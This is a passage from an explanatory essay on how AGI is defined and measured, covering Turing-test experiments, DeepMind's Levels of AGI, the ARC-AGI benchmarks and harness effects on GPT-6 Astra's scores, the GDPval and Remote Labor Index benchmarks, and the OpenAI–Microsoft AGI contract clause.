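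Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first ran an easier version of the game, in which each participant talked to a single partner for five minutes. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they report that participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

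They made a stricter experiment public in 2025 and published it in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA 23% of the time.

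Both language models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they had only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 38%. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games.

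If Turing's 70% were the pass mark, a machine would need to win only 30% of its games. GPT-4.5 did that even without the persona, and ELIZA came close, with 27% among the online workers. Jones and Bergen set a higher standard: a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Interrogators who paid no attention would also do no better than chance, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. The interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they cannot all have been guessing.

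Few researchers treated the result as the arrival of AGI. Even Chen and colleagues, who argue that AGI already exists, put Turing-style conversation on the lowest of their three tiers of evidence. The transcripts help explain why. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Some correctly identified the human because the witness did not know something they thought any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing knowledge.

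The effect of the persona is stronger evidence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to act like a shy teenager, although the network and its knowledge were the same in both conditions, so the increase did not come from greater general intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot explain everything, because a model that wins most of its games has seemed more human than real people in direct comparison. They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which also explains how a machine could outscore humans. They suggest harder versions, with games that last for hours, expert interrogators, or rewards for correct answers. Passing those would show that a model was a better imitator, but not that it could manage a project or learn a trade.

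### Levels of AGI

A group at Google DeepMind had rejected the Turing test as a measure of AGI well before that experiment, partly because language models could already pass some versions of it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions, including Turing's and Gubrud's, and drew six principles from them:

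- Capabilities, not processes. A definition should cover what a system can do, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
- Generality and performance. A system that attempts everything but is often wrong does not qualify, and neither does a brilliant specialist.
- Cognitive and metacognitive tasks. An AGI needs no body, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.
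- Potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job qualifies even if laws or customs keep it out of the job.
- Ecological validity. Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even where those are harder to grade.
- The path, not a single endpoint. A definition should have levels, like the official levels of automation for cars.

The result is a grid with rows for performance and two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". The examples are the group's own, from 2023.

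| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
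| 4: Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

The percentiles for Levels 2 to 4 refer to adults who have the skill being tested. Morris and colleagues would judge a system's written English only against people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels harder to reach than they sound. If one adult in ten can program, a system that programs better than all the non-programmers and half of the programmers outperforms 95% of adults, but it is only at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. It would be rated Competent at programming, well short of Expert.

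To rate a system as Competent AGI, an examiner would first need a broad list of mental tasks, including some that test learning. For each task, the examiner would find skilled adults, decide which tools they and the system may use, and test both. Finally, the examiner would check whether the system reaches the human median on the required share of tasks.

The grid does not fix the share of cognitive tasks on which a Competent AGI must reach the median. Morris and colleagues write at one point that it is "most" tasks, and at another that it will probably be very high but below 100%. A system that reached the median on 70% of the tasks would be Competent by the first standard but still Emerging by the second. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

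There is no agreed task list either, and the group deliberately did not propose one. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, and the group wanted people from many disciplines and organisations to help choose the tasks. Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. The tasks closest to real life are often open-ended, so grading them takes human judgment. The group therefore called for a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks.

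With a list like that, it is much easier to show that a system is not an AGI than to show that it is. One task that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to exclude it, so a system that passes can still be excluded later if someone finds such a task.

The framework is more useful for comparing definitions. Morris and colleagues assign Level 1 to the 2023 claim that models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs, Level 2 to most older ideas of AGI, and Level 4 to OpenAI's standard, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore just be thinking of different levels. The Level 1 label, "Emerging AGI", adds to the confusion because, read literally, it makes GPT-4 an AGI of the lowest grade.

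The 2023 placings were approximate. The group judged leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, still described the systems of about 2024 as no more than Emerging by this standard. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". That would exclude GPT-5, then ten months old. However, this is a general remark rather than a test result, and it predates GPT-6 Astra by about three months.

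A grid with only two columns cannot show how much breadth a system lacks, which is a problem if breadth is what current models are missing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A system at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains. The five levels describe partial breadth better, but someone must still decide what counts as one domain.

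### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet took a different approach to the missing task list. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so he wanted tasks that nobody could have practised. Each task in his 2019 test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. An easy rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

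*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, explains what each version was designed to test. In the first, every task was different and came with only a few examples, so that a program could not succeed by memorising answers or finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. Making language models larger helped little, and models that answer without working through a problem first still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose only when developers let models adapt or reason during the test. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models showed clear gains from reasoning at about the same time.

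ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for an average task in the first version and about 300 in the second. The foundation tested the new tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that scores still rose quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% under tight limits on computing. Among commercial systems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined its answers with Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, at $30 a task.

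Some of this progress may have come from training on similar tasks. The tasks are easy to check automatically, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the solutions. While testing Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training. It believes such training had considerably reduced the need for fresh reasoning on both versions of the test, whether or not developers intended this.

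ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Each level builds on the one before. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most of the games are private, and these are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them.

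The score depends on how many actions a player takes when first encountering a game. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets (10/20)² = 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets (10/100)² = 1%. Later levels count for more, extra credit for beating the baseline is capped, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A total of 60% therefore does not mean a system solved 60% of the games.

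The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by at least some of the people who tried it. It doesn't show that a typical person can solve them all. The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game, and considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method would put the average well below 100% anyway, since people who give up score zero and slow players lose marks.

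When the test was released, Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, six months after the release, Astra scored 62.7% and, on the same day, 99.9%.

### One model with two scores

The two scores come from two harnesses, which send the model different information about earlier turns with each new state of the game. That information determines what the model can remember.

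With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote in its visible replies and lost the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game anew with every action. The harness also cut the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the private reasoning from turn to turn and summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI uses both features in its ordinary products, and neither contains any advice about the games.

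The difference resembles that between a detective who remembers a case and one who wakes each morning with no memory of it and has to rely on a notebook. Astra kept a good notebook, in a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
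|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At "high" effort the gap is even wider, at 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The same cause may explain why low effort does worse than none in the standard column. A model that does not reason privately can only think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

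TNW also corrected a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's two settings also raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The foundation defends its standard harness on the grounds that it tests every company's model under the same conditions and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. When it launched the benchmark, the foundation had good reason to distrust outside help. A harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the score partly reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote it. The foundation also published a program that scores 100% on the public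 games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness. For the same reasons, the claim is weak evidence until someone else confirms it on private games.

The adapter is a different kind of help because it only lets the model keep its own reasoning. The human testers could also remember their thoughts, so in that respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. But it makes the result harder to inspect, because outsiders cannot see the preserved reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them clearly, although at launch it had planned to use no harness for official results.

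Both 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for a system rather than a model alone, because a language model cannot play a game without software that passes it the state and carries out its moves. Removing the memory features leaves the same network with less memory, and there is no obvious reason to regard that version as the real Astra. A better distinction is between a harness that would help with almost any long task and one that contains knowledge of the test. If people credit the first kind to the machine and the second to its engineers, 99.9% is a fair measure of what OpenAI has built, but 62.7% remains the better figure for comparing it with rivals.

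The first AGI would then be a model together with a particular general-purpose harness, and its date might not match any model's release date. A model could fall short for months, then qualify when its developer changed how it stores old reasoning. The division between model and harness also shifts. The foundation recalls that outsiders first added step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas in today's harnesses to be built into models too.

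### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

Machines have beaten the world chess champion, fooled interrogators in a Turing test and come within a fraction of a point of full marks on ARC-AGI-3, and each time many people have denied that the machine was generally intelligent. Critics may be moving the goalposts by naming a new ability that machines lack whenever a machine acquires the last one. Alternatively, each test may have been a poor proxy that a machine could pass without having the general ability it was supposed to indicate. What the designers wrote beforehand helps to distinguish these explanations, because the goalposts can have moved only if someone had already said that passing the test would show general intelligence.

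The complaint is strongest for the Turing test. Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines think, and he thought that passing would count for something even if failing did not. After GPT-4.5's result, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* called for further conditions to be met before anyone said that AI had passed. Someone who had accepted the original rules and asked for stricter ones only after a machine had won would be moving the goalposts.

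Still, people doubted the reliability of human judges long before GPT-4.5, and the experiment supported those doubts. Turing imagined an interrogator who asked about sonnets, sums and chess problems, but interrogators now mostly ask about daily life and feelings. Jones and Bergen suggest that people stopped treating logic and arithmetic as signs of humanity because computers had become so good at them. If they are right, the test has changed as machines have improved, without critics rewriting its rules.

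The charge of moving the goalposts mostly fails against ARC-AGI-3. Its designers say it measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and when they introduced the games they wrote that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". They also said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". When Astra came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize praised the result and wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games are small, their rules never vary, and each has a definite goal, unlike most of life.

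The foundation's expectations did change, however. It had supposed that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This efficiency matters because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". A critic who now said that efficiency had never been important would be moving the goalposts. But a critic could fairly reply that the score counts only moves within a game. It leaves out both what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's own definition would count, and the cost of running it. At 99.9%, Astra cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

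The test's designers contributed to the confusion. They put "AGI" in its name, and in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) they aimed to make the third version the most useful benchmark "pointing toward AGI". Because they replace each version once machines master it, the series can show only what machines still lack. A score of 99.9% therefore does not mean that AGI is 0.1% away, although a reader will naturally suppose so. The series could support the conclusion that AGI has been reached only if its designers kept looking for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, and could no longer find any.

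On the whole, the record fits the second explanation better. Deep Blue's skill did not extend beyond chess, GPT-4.5's success depended on instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and scores on the first two ARC tests were probably due partly to practice. The tests still provided evidence of narrower advances. Reasoning models improved on ARC-AGI-1 scores when larger models without that ability had made little progress. More games of the same kind cannot show whether Astra's skill at unfamiliar games carries over to unfamiliar work.

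But the poor-proxy explanation is too convenient if critics can use it after every result. Anyone who thinks ARC-AGI-3 was the wrong test can say now which result would change their mind, as Morris and colleagues invite people to do by adding tasks to a common list. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favors giving up the search for a threshold, arguing that abilities arrive unevenly and so there is "no clear finish line". It argues that policy should instead follow three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It adds that a system could fail to count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes, yet still threaten national security.

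## Economic definitions, a contract and company claims

Some definitions of AGI are based on whether a machine can do the jobs that people do. This is meant to avoid inferring a machine's usefulness from its skill at a game or in conversation, which may not carry over to other tasks. Employers also have long experience in judging whether a job has been done well. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which mentions mines and factories, was an early example.

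### Jobs as a test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". As quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed that AI programs pass if they can do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and that the fraction of those jobs machines can do measures progress. He included physical jobs, and his lecture slides list a housekeeping cleaner and a roofer's helper as well as a convention planner, a receptionist, a financial examiner and a computer programmer. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as even more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and earn a degree.

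OpenAI adopted a related standard in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers most work instead of all jobs, so a machine that beat people at 60% of all work and could not do the rest would meet OpenAI's standard but fail Nilsson's test. OpenAI's standard also requires the machine to do better than people, so one that did every job acceptably but slightly worse than a person would pass only Nilsson's test.

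OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. An AI that gave brilliant advice but needed a person to carry out every step might meet this definition without being "highly autonomous".

### What the Charter's wording leaves open

"Most" can refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. These can give different answers, as in an imaginary economy of 100 workers who all work the same hours:

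| Kind of work | Distinct tasks | Workers | Hourly wage | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and cleaning | 40 | 60 | $15 | no |
| Office work | 25 | 30 | $40 | yes |
| Engineering and law | 35 | 10 | $100 | yes |

The system outperforms people at 60% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 40% of the hours worked. The two kinds of work it does well account for 71% of wages, or $2,200 of the $3,100 that the economy pays per hour. It is therefore an AGI when measured by tasks or wages, but not by hours.

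Wages also change once machines can do the work. Suppose competition from the system pushes pay for office work, engineering and law down to $10 an hour. Those jobs then account for $400 of the $1,300 in total wages, and the system's share falls from 71% to 31%, although its abilities have not changed. Anyone who weights work by wages must therefore say which year's wages to use.

The choice of year also affects which work counts. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do much of that work far better than people did, but farm machinery is not considered a step towards AGI. If "work" instead means whatever people are currently paid to do, the threshold rises as machines improve, because people move to jobs that machines cannot do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, suggest a way between the two. They point out that electronic calculators took over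 the job of human calculators but could not do the jobs those workers moved to. An AI with general mental skills could learn the new jobs too. On this view, a fair test would include work that did not exist when the developer built the system.

"Outperform" also doesn't specify which humans the machines are compared with or whether cost counts. Survey researchers resolve some of this ambiguity by asking about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

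The Charter appears to refer to what a system can do, whether or not anyone employs it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to distinguish ability from adoption. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. Adoption figures therefore lag behind ability.

Economic definitions can also measure something other than whether a machine can do human work. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, notes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Self-service checkouts, for example, reduced the need for cashiers by having customers scan the goods. *Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects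 had larger budgets and more hours. Neither finding shows whether a machine could have done the original work alone.

Finally, someone must decide what is "economically valuable". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, called this a value judgment in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and it leaves out much of care and ethical judgment. A nursery worker's day counts as economically valuable, for example, but a parent earns nothing for doing the same things at home. Johnson asked why economic value should define general intelligence at all. One answer is that OpenAI's definition suits people who want to know when AI will disrupt the economy, though it is much less useful to people who want to understand minds.

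### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks published in October 2025 compare AI systems with professionals on real work. Neither is presented as a test for AGI, but they come closest to measuring what the Charter describes.

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on computers, meaning that at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 of the 831 occupations for which they had calculated wages. Workers in those 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

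Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average and may involve spreadsheets, slide decks, design files or video. Other members of the same occupation ranked the human's work against the AI's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders could sometimes identify the AI's work, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

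Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks that the researchers graded this way. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 was strong on accuracy but lost mainly because of poor formatting. Telling it to check its work carefully, together with some changes to its harness, raised its results by about five percentage points. OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI can do valuable work, but it published a ranking that put a competitor first.

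A score of about 50% on GDPval can mean different things in the Charter's terms. A system could get that score by winning 51% of comparisons on every task, in which case it barely outperforms people on each one. It could also win every comparison on 51% of the tasks and lose all the others, which would mean it clearly outperforms people at about half the work.

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from completed professional projects. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, then added some projects from elsewhere. After screening 550 submissions from the freelancers, they ended up with 240 projects in areas such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

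Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the human's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The professionals had charged $143,991 for all the projects, and those that GPT-5 completed acceptably were worth $1,180. The cruder failures included empty files, drawings made of simple shapes, and an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

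| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages | 23 Upwork categories, plus a few other projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Human baseline | one professional's finished work | one professional's finished work |
| Success | an expert ranks the AI's work equal or higher | a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good |
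| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 8.3% and its Fable 5 15.8%. The increase reflects better harnesses as well as better models. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 per project. In the later tests, Fable 5 could spend $150, and a second AI agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The human professionals could also revise their work, so the change makes the comparison fairer, but it makes the trend harder to interpret.

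The later tests also showed that human graders are hard to replace. An automated judge, which the Center for AI Safety had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI judges are weak at the same things as AI workers.

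GDPval has no equally direct update. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 1,861 in the summer of 2026 on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is an Elo score, like those in chess, so it measures how a model compares with other models rather than how often it matches a professional.

### One system, two very different results

GPT-5 was competitive on one benchmark, where the leading model nearly matched professionals, but it failed more than 98% of the projects on the other, the Remote Labor Index. Differences in scoring explain some of this gap. On the first benchmark, an expert compares two reports and may prefer the AI's because the human's is badly organised, even if a client would send both back. The Remote Labor Index compares the AI's work with human work known to be good enough, so one serious defect makes the AI's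 work fail, however good the rest is.

Longer projects also offer more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of such projects without a mistake. This calculation fits the launch results well, but later evidence counts against it as the main explanation. If mistakes accumulated in this way, success would fall as projects became longer. The Center for AI Safety instead found that success rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The center therefore declined to use METR's measure, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

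The kind of work seems to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. That description leaves out GDPval's design files and video, but the two benchmarks do differ in emphasis. Many projects on the Remote Labor Index require a worker to look at a building from several angles, listen to a recording or play a game to see whether it works. Agents often could not make these checks, so they delivered work with mistakes that a person would have noticed at once. They did best at writing, image generation, simple audio work and code for charts.

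The two results are therefore compatible, and how close GPT-5 came to the Charter's standard depends on how much valuable work resembles each benchmark. Both benchmarks exclude physical labour and work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. GDPval also gives the system all the context in advance, although finding out what a client wants is often much of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. A system could get full marks on both benchmarks and still not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

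On this evidence, GPT-5 did not meet the Charter's standard. GPT-4 was in neither benchmark's launch results, but it is weaker than GPT-5, so it would be hard to argue that it met the standard in 2023. There is less evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no score for it, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it ranked well below its predecessor's position on GDPval-AA v2.

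Other tests of Astra point to progress in autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of long professional tasks, gives Astra a pass rate of 42.6%, about three points behind the leading model. However, these figures cannot show whether Astra outperforms human professionals without the professionals' pass rate on the same tasks.

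### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. Microsoft first invested in the company in July 2019. In the announcement, quoted in Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

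The companies did not publish the contract, and accounts differ about what a declaration of AGI would have ended. Willison, a software developer, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on the dispute over AGI, OpenAI's board could make the declaration, and Microsoft would then have lost its rights to any later technology. The essay explains this by OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, under which investors could profit from the technology up to that point, but an AGI would be too important for one company to own.

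This arrangement let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been achieved, even though OpenAI had a large stake in declaring it early and Microsoft would benefit from any delay. The Charter's definition would not have helped much in a dispute, because each side could have interpreted "most economically valuable work" in its own favour.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, which Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Huxiu instead describes the profit condition as a second trigger alongside the board's declaration. On that account, the board could declare AGI before the profit condition was met.

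The $100 billion figure is a peculiar definition of intelligence because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors. If a rival released an equally good model for free, OpenAI's model might no longer be able to generate $100 billion, and it would stop being an AGI even though its abilities hadn't changed. A company could also make that much from a narrow product. The figure makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so the threshold marked the point at which its systems could generate enough profit to pay those investors everything they were owed. After that, the investors would have little reason to object if the technology passed out of their control.

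Even so, the $100 billion threshold was imprecise, because the condition referred to the ability to generate profits, which a system might have years before it earned them. Lawyers could have argued over whether a model had reached the threshold if forecasters expected it to earn $10 billion a year for ten years.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to passages Willison quotes from their announcement, until AGI Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service Azure would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

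The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide for itself whether it had achieved AGI, but the experts would still have needed a definition to apply. A joint statement of 27 February 2026 said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the procedure remained the same, but it did not give the definition.

The condition disappeared two months later, on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage but up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that percentage at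 20.

The statement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later supported that reading when, according to Huxiu, he told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

The published record does not establish whether the companies dropped the clause because nobody could define AGI. They had commercial reasons to rewrite the deal that were unrelated to that difficulty. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use large numbers of Amazon's chips, and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the arrangement. Ending the exclusivity removed a cause of conflict.

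Aguilera Briones argued that a definition for contracts must allow independent judges to reach the same verdict. The companies reportedly tried a declaration by one party and a sum of money as tests for AGI, and then agreed on a panel of experts. Dates have since replaced these terms. They meet his requirement because judges can agree on whether a date has passed, but they no longer serve the clause's original purpose, since the 2032 date applies whether or not OpenAI has built an AGI.

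A looser term can work in a contract if little depends on it, or if courts have settled its meaning in earlier cases. "Reasonable care" is vague, but judges have applied it for centuries. No court has ruled on whether a machine was an AGI. Microsoft's rights also became more valuable as the technology approached the point at which the contract might have ended them, so the companies would have had the most reason to fight over the definition when they needed to apply it.

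### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026, four months after the contract changed. At the briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Information Age reports. He predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term had become more of a mission-level, almost spiritual concept. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim to have achieved AGI in its launch materials.

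His statement is weaker than many headlines suggested. He predicted where later observers will place the threshold for AGI, but did not say that Astra met the Charter's definition. The prediction could come true even if Astra never outperforms people at most work, because observers may judge earlier systems differently in hindsight.

Other OpenAI leaders gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that a week earlier Altman had told TIME the company was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had covered 80% of the distance. He would have to define the endpoint before anyone could check that figure. According to Information Age, Altman also called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*.

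Calling a term irrelevant is somewhat at odds with predicting when a system will deserve it, though Altman could reply that he was only saying how he would use the word. OpenAI seems to rely on the term less than it used to. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the company's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than its 2018 Charter did.

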